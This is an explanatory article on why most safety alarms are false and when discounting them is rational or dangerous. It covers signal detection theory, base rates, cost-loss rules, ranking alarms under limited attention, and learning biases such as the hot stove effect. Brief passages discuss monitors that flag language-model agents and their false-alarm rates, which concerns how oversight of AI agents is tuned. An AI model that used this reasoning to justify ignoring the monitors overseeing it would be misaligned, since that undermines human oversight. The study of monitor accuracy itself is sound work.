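# How autonomous agents come to discount noisy safety alarms, and when that is dangerous

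## Why most safety alarms are false

A safety alarm is a signal from a sensor, a monitor, a test or a person that something dangerous may be happening. Smoke detectors, heart monitors, intrusion-detection software and programs that watch AI agents all produce them. Whoever receives the alarms (a nurse, a security team, a piece of software) has an attention budget, which is the time, money or computation available for checking them. This budget is often too small to investigate every alarm, so some have to wait or go unchecked.

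Suppose an operator works the night shift at a chemical plant with eight gas detectors. Checking an alarm means walking to the detector with a handheld meter, which takes half an hour. The detector in the pump room has sounded most nights for months, and nearly every time the operator has found nothing. The next time it sounds, the operator might discount the alarm, which means giving it less weight, by doubting that there is a leak, checking another alarm first, or silencing it without going to check.

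Doubting an alarm and failing to respond to it can occur separately. An operator can be nearly sure that a gas alarm is false and still check it before anything else, because gas from that room would reach a furnace. A rule that mutes a detector after ten false alarms suppresses the response to the eleventh without anybody forming a belief about it. Believing an alarm less is often correct, since even good sensors can produce mostly false alarms. Whether the alarm should also go unchecked depends on how much effort a check takes and what harm a timely response would prevent.

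The false alarms have two sources. Safe and dangerous situations can give similar readings, and dangerous situations are usually rare.

### Overlapping readings and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which deals with similar readings that may come from a signal or from noise, grew out of radar, where an operator had to tell a faint echo from the noise of the receiver. *Threshold Signals* (Lawson and Uhlenbeck, 1950) records the wartime work at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, including a theory of the "ideal observer" begun by their colleague A. J. F. Siegert. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) states the problem in a general form, in which an observer receives a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. According to *John Swets*, a profile by the Association for Psychological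 Science, the psychologist borrowed the idea from radar experts and adapted it to human decisions.

Suppose the pump-room detector takes one reading an hour. In safe hours the readings average 50 units, but they vary with humidity, solvent fumes and drift in the electronics. During a leak they average 79.3. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, so the highest safe readings overlap with the lowest leak readings, and a reading of 68 could come from either.

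The sensitivity of the detector, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of that standard deviation:

d′ = (average dangerous reading − average safe reading) / standard deviation

For the pump room, this gives 29.3 / 10, or 2.93. If d′ were zero, the two curves would coincide and a reading would carry no information.

Whatever the detector's sensitivity, the designer must also pick a threshold, and every reading above it triggers the alarm. If there is a leak, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no leak, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of real hazards on which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which it sounds. These two rates fully describe the alarm's performance, because subtracting them from 100% gives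 the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate. With its threshold at 66.4 units, the pump-room detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the alarm never sounds, to 100% on both, where it always sounds. An alarm that went off at random would lie on the straight line between these ends, and the higher a sensor's d′, the further its curve bows above that line. Moving along the curve doesn't require a better sensor, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reaching a higher curve does require a better sensor. To keep its 90% hit rate with a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%, the pump-room detector would need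 a d′ of about 3.86.

Software monitors have the same problem. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied 510 alarms that safety monitors had raised about language-model agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools. Real and false alarms were mixed together across the full range of the monitors' own risk scores, so a stricter cutoff would have discarded real alarms along with false ones.

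### From the hit rate to precision

An operator who hears the alarm needs to know how likely a leak is now. That probability is the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are real (doctors call it the positive predictive value). It depends on both rates and also on the base rate, how often the hazard is present among the situations monitored.

The link between them is Bayes' rule. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either there is a hazard and the alarm sounds, which has probability base rate × hit rate, or there is no hazard and the alarm sounds anyway, which has probability (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. Precision is the first probability as a share of the sum:

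precision = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

If one reading in 1,000 falls during a leak, then 100 out of 100,000 readings do, and the alarm sounds on 90 of them. The other 99,900 readings are safe, and the alarm sounds on 5% of those, which is 4,995. So 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, a precision of about 1.8%. If the detector takes one reading an hour and each hour counts as a separate case, the operator hears a little more than one alarm a day from the pump room and a real one about every six and a half weeks. Eight such detectors would produce about ten alarms a day.

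If leaks become ten times rarer, at one reading in 10,000, the detector still raises about 5,000 false alarms but only 9 real ones, and precision falls to 0.18%. So as a plant gets safer, each alarm from the same detector is less likely to be real. If instead the false-alarm rate falls tenfold, to 0.5%, while the base rate stays at 1 in 1,000 and the hit rate at 90%, there are about 500 false alarms and 90 real ones, and precision rises to 15%. Improving the hit rate helps much less. A detector that caught every leak but still had a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 2%.

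Writing the same rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see why. The odds of a hazard after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the pump room that ratio is 90 / 5, or 18, so the alarm raises the odds of a leak from 1:999 to roughly 1:55. The alarm still carries a good deal of information, even though it is false 98 times in 100 because a leak was very unlikely to begin with.

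Cutting false alarms tenfold without missing more leaks requires a better sensor. A designer who has only the old sensor can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more leaks. The figures below are for the pump-room detector, which has a d′ of 2.93, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Threshold (units) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per 100,000 readings | False alarms per 100,000 readings | Precision |
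|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.0 | 99% | 27% | 99 | about 27,400 | 0.4% |
| 66.4 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 75.8 | 64% | 0.5% | 64 | about 500 | 11% |
| 84.2 | 31% | 0.03% | 31 | about 31 | 50% |

To make half of its alarms real, this detector has to miss more than two-thirds of the leaks. (The exact figures in the last row lean heavily on the bell-curve assumption, since they come from the far tail of the safe readings, where real instruments may well behave differently.)

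In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the threshold that an ideal decision-maker would choose. If all errors count the same, it is d′/2 + ln(odds of safety)/d′ standard deviations above the average safe reading, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the pump room, this is 3.82 standard deviations, or about 88 units. At that threshold, the detector would catch only about 18% of leaks and make about 88 errors in 100,000 readings, compared with 100 for a plant with no detector. The original setting, which catches nine leaks in ten, makes 5,005 errors, so a useful detector looks about fifty times worse than no detector when all errors count the same.

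Some errors are worse than others. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means searching a suitcase and annoying a passenger, while a miss may let a bomb onto the plane. The rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high alarm threshold, but the harm a miss could do is a reason to set a low one. Designers who choose a low threshold will get many false alarms, and for very rare hazards there may be no threshold that avoids both misses and frequent false alarms.

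*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this arithmetic to devices that warn a driver of an impending crash. Engineers had by then built systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. But collisions are so rare that when a system gave a warning, the probability that a crash was really impending could still be quite low. Experience with other technologies suggested that drivers would dislike the false warnings.

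In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculates how likely it is that an alarm from software that detects break-ins to a computer network is real. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

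Axelsson then imagines a small installation whose computers log a million records a day, including two attempted intrusions that leave traces in ten records each, so 2 in every 100,000 records are signs of an intrusion. If a detector flags all of these records and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of them, the share falls to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Several of the systems whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000. The best signature-based detectors, which look for the marks of known attacks, came close to that rate, while detectors that flag anything unusual were much further off.

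The traffic and intrusion figures were assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged, and would differ at another installation. But false alarms would still dominate unless intrusions became enormously more common. Axelsson expected that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to check them all. This was more of a guess, because nobody had yet run the experiment for intrusion detection. Such behavior would be a case of alarm fatigue, in which people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or not at all.

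### Two meanings of "false-alarm rate"

Much of the confusion about alarms comes from the phrase "false-alarm rate", which means the share of safe readings that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The pump-room detector gives 4,995 false alarms in 99,900 safe readings, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Those false alarms make up 98% of its 5,085 alarms.

A set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows the same gap in real data. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, tabulates the results. The forecaster, Finley, predicted a tornado 100 times, and 72% of those warnings were false. Yet he raised a false warning in only 2.6% of the 2,752 cases without a tornado. He was right 96.6% of the time overall, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

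Specialists also confuse the share of alarms that are false with the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four came to nothing. The accepted term for that quantity is the false alarm *ratio*, and the same researchers later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). They also surveyed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used these terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Axelsson defines the false-alarm rate as a share of the harmless events, but also calls a rate of "50% or so" high for a human operator, which makes sense only as a share of the alarms. Yan and colleagues report that between 39.4% and 57.9%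 of the alarms about language-model agents concerned safe runs, and call this a high false-positive rate, though it is also a share of alarms.

The mix-up matters when someone applies a test figure to real use. A monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate should hold up reasonably well if the situations are similar, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, changes with the base rate. If a fifth of the agent runs in a test are unsafe and half of the monitor's alarms are real, each alarm multiplies the odds that a run is unsafe by 4. When the same monitor is used where one run in 1,000 is unsafe, about 0.4% of its alarms will be real.

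An operator who takes a 5% false-alarm rate to mean that 95% of alarms are real will trust the pump-room detector far too much, and will probably feel misled within a week. It is also a mistake to conclude that the detector is broken because 98% of its alarms are false. It still catches nine leaks in ten and stays silent through 95% of the safe hours.

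## When ignoring an alarm is the right decision

An operator should ignore an alarm when checking it costs more than it saves on average. Suppose that checking a pump-room alarm takes half an hour of the operator's time, which costs $30, and that finding a leak promptly saves $18,000. About 1.8% of the alarms are real, so the average check saves about $320. The operator should therefore check the alarm, even though the check will very probably turn up nothing.

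To derive the general rule, call the precision p, the cost of responding C and the loss averted L. Responding costs C whether or not the alarm is real. Not responding costs L if the alarm is real and nothing if it is false, which averages out at p × L. So the agent should respond whenever

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

For the pump room, C / L is 1 in 600. If leaks became ten times rarer, the average check would save $32, which is barely enough to justify it. If they became a hundred times rarer, it would save about $3, and the operator should not go to check.

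L is the harm that a response prevents, which can be much less than the harm the hazard does. If an automatic valve would shut off the gas within minutes anyway, a prompt check might save only $1,000. The same alarm would then be worth about $18, and ignoring it would be correct. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) includes this correction in its model of a worker who is ordered to leave a building. In its example, leaving costs the worker $200 and the disaster costs $1.5 million, but if the threat is real, a worker who leaves still has a 1% chance of suffering the disaster. L is therefore 99% of $1.5 million, and the worker should leave if the chance of a real threat is above about 1 in 7,400.

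Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather forecasting system, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977 and uses it to value forecasts for users with different ratios of C to L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy costs six villagers an hour each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. They should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. In the story they give up when about two-thirds of the cries have been false, but that means about a third were real, so on these figures they were wrong to stop responding.

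Sometimes an alarm carries real information but still shouldn't change what the agent does. Berg and Hoffrage (2009), in *Compressed Environments*, show that this can be true even for an agent with unlimited time to think. Tiredness and the time of day both predict car accidents, but wearing a seat belt takes so little effort that a driver should do it on every trip, regardless of either. In the other case, a change in the probability of a loss is offset by a change in its size. In Berg and Hoffrage's example, a group that has just lost members in a raid is more likely to have its boat stolen, but the boat is worth less with fewer people to sail it. If theft becomes twice as likely and the boat loses half its value, the group should guard it as much as before.

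### The best threshold and the smoke detector principle

The cost-loss rule also tells a designer where to set the alarm threshold. In the standard formula, which Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, restate before criticizing it, the alarm should sound at any reading for which

(likelihood of the reading in danger / likelihood in safety) > odds of safety × (cost of a false alarm / net saving from a hit)

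In the pump room, the odds of safety are 999 to 1, a false alarm costs $30, and a hit saves $17,970 ($18,000 − $30). The right-hand side is therefore 1.67, so the detector should sound at any reading at least 1.67 times as likely during a leak as in a safe hour. With the two bell curves from the previous section, that threshold is d′/2 + ln(1.67)/d′ = 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe reading, or 66.4 units, which is the detector's existing setting. When all errors counted the same, the best threshold was about 88 units, and the detector would have missed most leaks. Counting a missed leak as 600 times worse than a wasted walk lowers the threshold to 66.4 units, and as a result 98% of the alarms are false.

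In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why pain, coughing, vomiting and panic so often occur when nothing is wrong. These defenses do little harm compared with what they prevent, so a well-regulated body will produce many of them unnecessarily, just as a good smoke detector goes off when somebody makes toast. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse had already stated that a defense is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm by more than the harm it does.

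Nesse's conclusion from the lion example that 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share of all flights that are false is lower. In Nesse's own calculations in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), with a harm 1,000 times as bad as the defense, a d′ of 2 and danger behind one cue in ten, the best threshold makes 89% of responses false, not 99.9%. In the pump room, a reading of exactly 66.4 units has a 1 in 600 chance of being a leak, but the average alarm has a chance of about 1 in 56. An operator who can see the reading can therefore do better than one who hears only a buzzer.

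The principle doesn't justify every precaution. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000. The lost parking may well be worth more than the easier access, in which case a town would be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### Ranking alarms when there isn't time for all of them

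So far each alarm has had a fixed cost of responding. Under a limited attention budget, the real cost of checking one alarm is that another goes unchecked. The agent should therefore rank alarms by

precision × loss averted / hours needed for the check

and work down the list until the time runs out. If a plan spends an hour on alarms worth 12 units an hour while alarms worth 40 go unchecked, moving that hour gains 28 units, so no plan that breaks the ranking can be the best one.

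*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves this for checks of equal length, even when the agent doesn't know in advance how many it will have time for. When lengths differ, the ranking can go slightly wrong near the end of the day. With one hour left, an agent might start a 40-minute check worth 50 units when two half-hour checks worth 30 each would have filled the hour and gained 60. The loss is never larger than the value of one check.

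Suppose an agent has 10 hours a day and each check takes 15 minutes, so it can make 40 checks. Sensor A gives 40 alarms a day, of which 30% are real, and a timely response to a real one averts a loss of 10 units. Sensor B gives 20 alarms a day, of which only 1 in 1,000 is real, but a timely response to a real one averts a loss of 10,000 units. Checking all 60 alarms would take 15 hours.

Checking an alarm from A averts an average of 0.3 × 10, or 3 units, which is 12 units per hour. Checking one from B averts an average of 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 units, which is 40 per hour. The agent should check all 20 alarms from B, which takes five hours and averts an average of 200 units a day. It should spend the other five hours on half of the alarms from A, which averts another 60, for a total of 260. If it ranked alarms by precision alone, it would spend all ten hours on A and avert only 120.

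Ranking by precision would look better than the best plan on almost any day, because it catches 12 real hazards a day instead of six. But the best plan also catches one hazard from B every 50 days or so. Over those 50 days, its 301 catches are worth 13,000 units in total, compared with 6,000 for the 600 catches from ranking by precision.

The value of the last hour spent on checks sets the threshold for checking a new alarm. With a 10-hour budget, that hour goes to sensor A and is worth 12 units, or 3 units per check. Any new alarm worth less than this should go unchecked. This is the cost-loss rule, with the value of the last hour in place of the cost of responding. The same value shows whether a larger budget is worthwhile. If another hour of staff time costs 8 units, the agent should buy hours until it can check everything.

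| Budget (hours a day) | Best plan | Units averted a day | Units averted when ranking by precision alone | Price of attention (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 of B, none of A | 160 | 48 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 of B, 20 of A | 260 | 120 | 12 |
| 16 | 20 of B, 40 of A | 320 | 320 | 0 |

With only four hours, the agent can make 16 checks and should use them all on B. Four alarms from B still go unchecked every day, and about once every 250 days one of those will be real and cause a loss of 10,000 units. Reordering the checks can't prevent this, but a fifth hour would.

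Ranking alarms by precision alone is correct if every real alarm matters equally and takes equally long to check. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on finding illicit massage businesses, assumes equal benefits in its simplest model, where an agency with limited capacity picks the inspections with the highest total probability of success. The model extends to unequal benefits, and accounting for them can make a large difference. Vanderschueren and colleagues trained ranking models on 14 datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, marketing and customer retention. The model that ranked cases by their chance of success had an average precision of 0.66 among the cases it was likely to reach, but a profit score of only 0.25. The model that ranked them by payoff had a precision of 0.61 and a profit score of 0.36.

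Alarms usually arrive one at a time, so the agent can't rank them all before choosing which to check. *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) addresses this version of the problem, in which cases arrive at random times and an operator can examine only a limited number by hand. The agent should use a check now if it is worth more on this alarm than it would probably be worth later. The value an alarm needs to justify a check therefore rises when alarms come in faster than expected and falls toward zero near the end of a quiet shift.

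In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind in a simulation of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for human review for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through by default. One policy raised the alert threshold as the review queue grew, so a payment had to look more suspicious to be flagged when analysts were busier. Another kept its threshold fixed and blocked the most suspicious payments without review. The fixed policy lost less money to fraud with a full team of six analysts, but this advantage disappeared when the team was halved. Under the fixed policy, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed when analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with only 2% when the same hours followed the flow of payments.

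### What the rule assumes

Ranking the sensors requires an estimate of each loss and each precision, but rough estimates may do. Sensor B stays ahead of sensor A as long as its real alarms avert more than 3,000 units each, or more than 1 in 3,333 of its alarms are real. An agent could overestimate either number threefold and still choose the right plan. But if the true value were less than three-tenths of the estimate, sensor A's 40 alarms would come first and fill all ten hours, and B should get no checks. Errors that large are easy to make about an event that occurs once in 50 days.

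The calculation also treats alarms as independent. If one faulty power supply sets off all 20 of B's alarms on a typical day, one check may be enough to resolve them all, making the other 19 checks unnecessary. A false alarm today may also weaken the listener's response to one tomorrow. Roulston and Smith modeled listeners who comply less often as more of the warnings turn out false. In their simplest version, when protection costs almost nothing, the forecaster should wait until the event is about 58% likely before issuing a warning. If listeners always complied, the best threshold would be close to zero.

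Base rates also change. If B's alarms are ten times more likely to be real in the week after a repair, each one is worth 100 units that week, and a priority the agent set in a normal month will be wrong. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a constant base rate a good approximation only over fairly short periods, such as a season.

Finally, the cost-loss rule assumes a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average loss. Stephenson worked out what changes for an agent that fears an unusually bad month. In the example, a damaging event occurs on one day in 30, protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, and the forecaster can choose any point on a fixed ROC curve. The average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, where the system catches a little under half of the events. Losses in the worst months are lowest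 at a false-alarm rate of 23%, where it catches about three-quarters of them. So an agent that is averse to large losses should answer more alarms than the rule recommends and accept a somewhat higher average loss.

### When one loss ends everything

Averaging losses makes sense when the agent can absorb a loss and carry on. In the four-hour example, the agent misses a real alarm from B about once every 250 days and so loses an average of 40 units a day. If the first miss destroys the plant, the agent has no later days over which to average the loss. It has about a 23% chance of getting through a year without a miss.

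Part of the answer is to include the plant's future earnings in the loss. If the plant would otherwise have gone on to earn a million units, responding to a real alarm from B prevents a loss of a million units rather than 10,000. The fifth hour of checking, which covers the last four alarms from B, is then worth 4,000 units a day instead of 40, and the agent should give up almost anything else to do it.

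It is better to rank checks by how much each hour spent on them raises the chance of survival than to treat ruin as an infinite loss. If the loss were infinite, every alarm with any chance of being real would outrank all ordinary work, and two sensors that both guard against ruin would tie, even if one were much more precise. Ranking by survival also accounts for the possibility that responding can itself threaten survival.

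Trimmer and colleagues modelled an animal that chooses in each period between foraging, which adds one unit to its energy reserves, and fleeing, which uses one. It dies if it forages while a predator is near or if its reserves run out, and it must reach ten units to reproduce. In their baseline case, an animal with five units has about a 90% chance of reproducing if it forages safely, 86% if it flees, and zero if it forages with a predator nearby. It should therefore flee only when the probability of a predator is more than about 5%, and ignore signals too weak to raise the probability that high, even though foraging near a predator is fatal.

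Signal detection theory implies that an animal should flee more readily where predators are common. The model predicts the opposite when the danger is likely to last, because hiding uses up reserves and the danger will still be there in the next period. If the danger is likely to pass soon, it makes sense to hide until it does, as signal detection theory implies. An agent that can't wait out the danger needs enough reserves, or a large enough attention budget, to keep answering alarms.

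### When a cheap second look is possible

An agent can often do something between a full check and none, such as glancing at a camera or comparing the reading with a neighboring detector's. Suppose the agent with four hours a day can take a one-minute look at each of B's alarms, which clears 80% of the false ones and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones. Looking at all 20 takes 20 minutes, and fully checking the four or so that remain takes another hour. This averts 190 units a day on average, slightly less than the 200 from checking every alarm fully, but it leaves two hours and 40 minutes for sensor A. Ten checks there avert another 30 units, for a total of 220, compared with 160 without the quick look.

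The agent is now right to ignore 16 of B's alarms a day. An alarm that the second look has cleared has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being real. Investigating it would avert 0.6 units on average, while the same quarter of an hour at sensor A would avert 3. Ignoring these alarms is right only if the second look supplies new evidence, because two readings from the same faulty instrument will usually be wrong together.

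A second look is worth taking only if its result could change the decision. In Rigos and colleagues' example, a worker faces a threat that is present one time in 2,000, which is enough to justify leaving the building. If a sensor that is right 70% of the time shows no threat, the chance falls only to about 1 in 4,700, so the worker should still leave. The same reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time lowers the chance to about 1 in 18,000, and the worker should stay.

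The result must also arrive before the harm does. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) treats bridge closures as a series of such choices. In each period, the operator updates the bridge's estimated condition and compares the cost of a warning with the expected loss from a failure during that period. Waiting for another reading is reasonable while the bridge is unlikely to fail first. Once the expected loss exceeds the cost of closing the bridge, the operator should close it, even if the alarm is probably false.

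## How learning from experience pushes the weight too low

The ranking in the previous section works only if the agent knows roughly how often each sensor's alarms are real. Many agents have to learn this from the alarms they check. When real alarms are rare, most of these agents will undervalue the sensor, and an agent that then stops checking may never find out it was wrong.

### Giving up after twelve false alarms

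In the two-sensor example, checking an alarm from sensor B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a loss of 10,000 units, so it is worth 10 units on average. It takes the place of a check on sensor A worth 3 units, so its net value is 7 units.

Suppose an agent estimates this value from its own results. A standard rule, which both psychologists and designers of learning software use, moves the estimate part of the way toward each new result:

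new value = old value + step size × (result − old value)

The difference in brackets is the surprise, and the step size, here 0.1, sets how much of it is added to the estimate. Checking a false alarm gives a result of −3, the penalty for the check, while checking a real one gives 9,997. The agent keeps checking as long as its estimate is above zero.

If the agent starts with the correct value, +7, the first false alarm is a surprise of −10 and lowers the estimate to 6. The second is a surprise of −9 and lowers it to 5.1. After n false alarms in a row, the estimate is −3 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.14 after eleven and −0.18 after twelve, when the agent stops checking. The chance that the first twelve alarms are all false is 0.999¹², or about 99%. Since B gives 20 alarms a day, nearly every agent stops checking a valuable sensor before the first day is over.

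Catching a real alarm would help only temporarily. It would raise the estimate by about 1,000, but 56 false alarms in a row would bring it back below zero, and a run that long follows about 95% of the time. The same rule causes far less trouble with sensor A, where 30% of alarms are real and the chance of twelve false ones in a row is only 1.4%.

The rule's estimates are right on average. If the agent kept checking every alarm from B, whatever its current estimate, that estimate would average +7 in the long run. But it would be above zero only when one of the last 56 alarms had been real, which is about 5% of the time. The rest of the time it would be below zero, usually near −3, so an agent that acts on its current estimate would be wrong about 95% of the time.

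With a smaller step size, the agent keeps checking through more false alarms before it stops. A prior, a belief the agent holds before it has any results of its own, has the same effect. An agent with a prior worth 1,000 alarms starts as if it had already checked 1,000 and found one real. After n false alarms, it estimates the sensor's precision at 1 in (1,000 + n). It stops checking when that estimate falls below 3 in 10,000, the point at which a check is no longer worthwhile.

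| How the agent learns | False alarms in a row before it stops | Chance that it stops before the first real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1 | 12 | 99% |
| Step size 0.01 | 120 | 89% |
| Step size 0.001 | 1,204 | 30% |
| Prior worth 1,000 alarms | 2,334 | 10% |
| Prior worth 10,000 alarms | 23,334 | less than 1 in a billion |

An agent that is slower to discount alarms wastes more checks if the sensor is useless. If B broke and never gave another real alarm, the agent with a step size of 0.1 would waste 12 checks before it stopped, and the agent with the prior worth 1,000 alarms would waste 2,334. Those 2,334 checks would displace about 7,000 units of other work, which is still less than the loss averted by one real alarm.

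The agent can't get the prior from its own records, at least not for a long time. After 500 alarms, or 25 days of checking everything, 61% of agents have seen no real alarm, and the average value in their records is exactly −3. The other 39% have seen at least one, so their average is +17 or more. No agent has an average close to +7. A sensible prior has to come from elsewhere, such as the sensor's test results or the history of similar plants.

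### Underweighting rare events

People have a similar problem. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between decisions from description and decisions from experience. A weather forecast or the leaflet in a package of medicine is a description, but someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has only past experience to go on. People tend to give rare events more weight than their probability justifies when they read a description, and to act as if they gave them too little when they learn from experience.

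For example, people who choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but switch to the gamble within about five rounds of feedback. Checking an alarm is like taking the certain loss, and ignoring it is like taking the gamble.

Part of this underweighting comes from small samples, which often contain no rare events. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that such sampling error explains the gap between decisions made from description and those made from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error would produce. If so, a longer record of alarms would correct the sampling error but might not remove the rest of the underweighting.

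*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment in which 110 people and two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player saw how many points both options had given, which left little room for sampling error. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky option lost 1 point 90% of the time and gained 10 points the other 10%. The risky option was slightly better on average, and choosing it resembles checking a sensor that is usually wrong. People chose it only 28% of the time. Gemini chose it 14% to 16% of the time and GPT-4o mini 33% to 49%, depending on how the researchers presented the history.

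A second task reversed the payoffs, so that the risky option won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the other 10%. Choosing it resembles ignoring the sensor. The risky option was slightly worse on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%. A player would normally see the rare loss about ten times in 100 rounds, and people still favored the risky option in the last 20. But always choosing it lost only a tenth of a point per round on average, so the experiment can't show that anyone would neglect a rare loss of 10,000.

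The models and the people reached similar totals in different ways. Between 78% and 91% of the models' choices matched those of a player who always picks whichever option earned more points in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. Relying this heavily on the last round corresponds to a step size close to 1 in the update rule, which would make an agent abandon sensor B after a single false alarm. The models did this even when every prompt listed the entire history, from which they could have worked out the averages.

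Newer models trained in mathematical reasoning do better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as a 10% chance of 7 against a 20% chance of 4. They either stated the odds or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and compared the choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. Across all the questions, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to pass up the higher average payoff.

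Replacing the stated odds with a list of payoffs moved every model away from the best choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also got much worse. The conversational models' choices became far less consistent, but the curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to those choices gave small probabilities about the right weight or slightly too much, so these models didn't underweight the rare outcomes.

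An agent built on a good reasoning model may therefore be able to avoid the extreme recency that Horowitz and Plonsky found, at least when it is given the history as a list. But the rarest outcome in Ge and colleagues' gambles had a 10% chance, so even a list of 20 outcomes usually contained it. If the list held 500 false alarms from sensor B and no real one, a model that averaged the outcomes perfectly would still value a check at −3.

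### One-sided feedback and the hot stove effect

The players in these experiments could see how the option they didn't choose had turned out. But operators often get one-sided feedback, which means they learn whether an alarm was real only if they check it.

This makes underrating a sensor a much more lasting mistake than overrating it. An agent that overrates a sensor will keep checking it and discover the error, while one that underrates it stops checking and gets no more evidence. In the worked example, the agent's estimate would stay at −0.18 forever, which is only about 7 units from the truth but on the wrong side of zero.

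Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risky and unfamiliar options. Learners can avoid these options without disliking them, because anyone who repeats what has worked will drop some good options after a bad start. This happens most with risky options, because their results vary most. They also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias but makes the learner stay longer with bad options. The smaller step sizes in the table have the same two effects.

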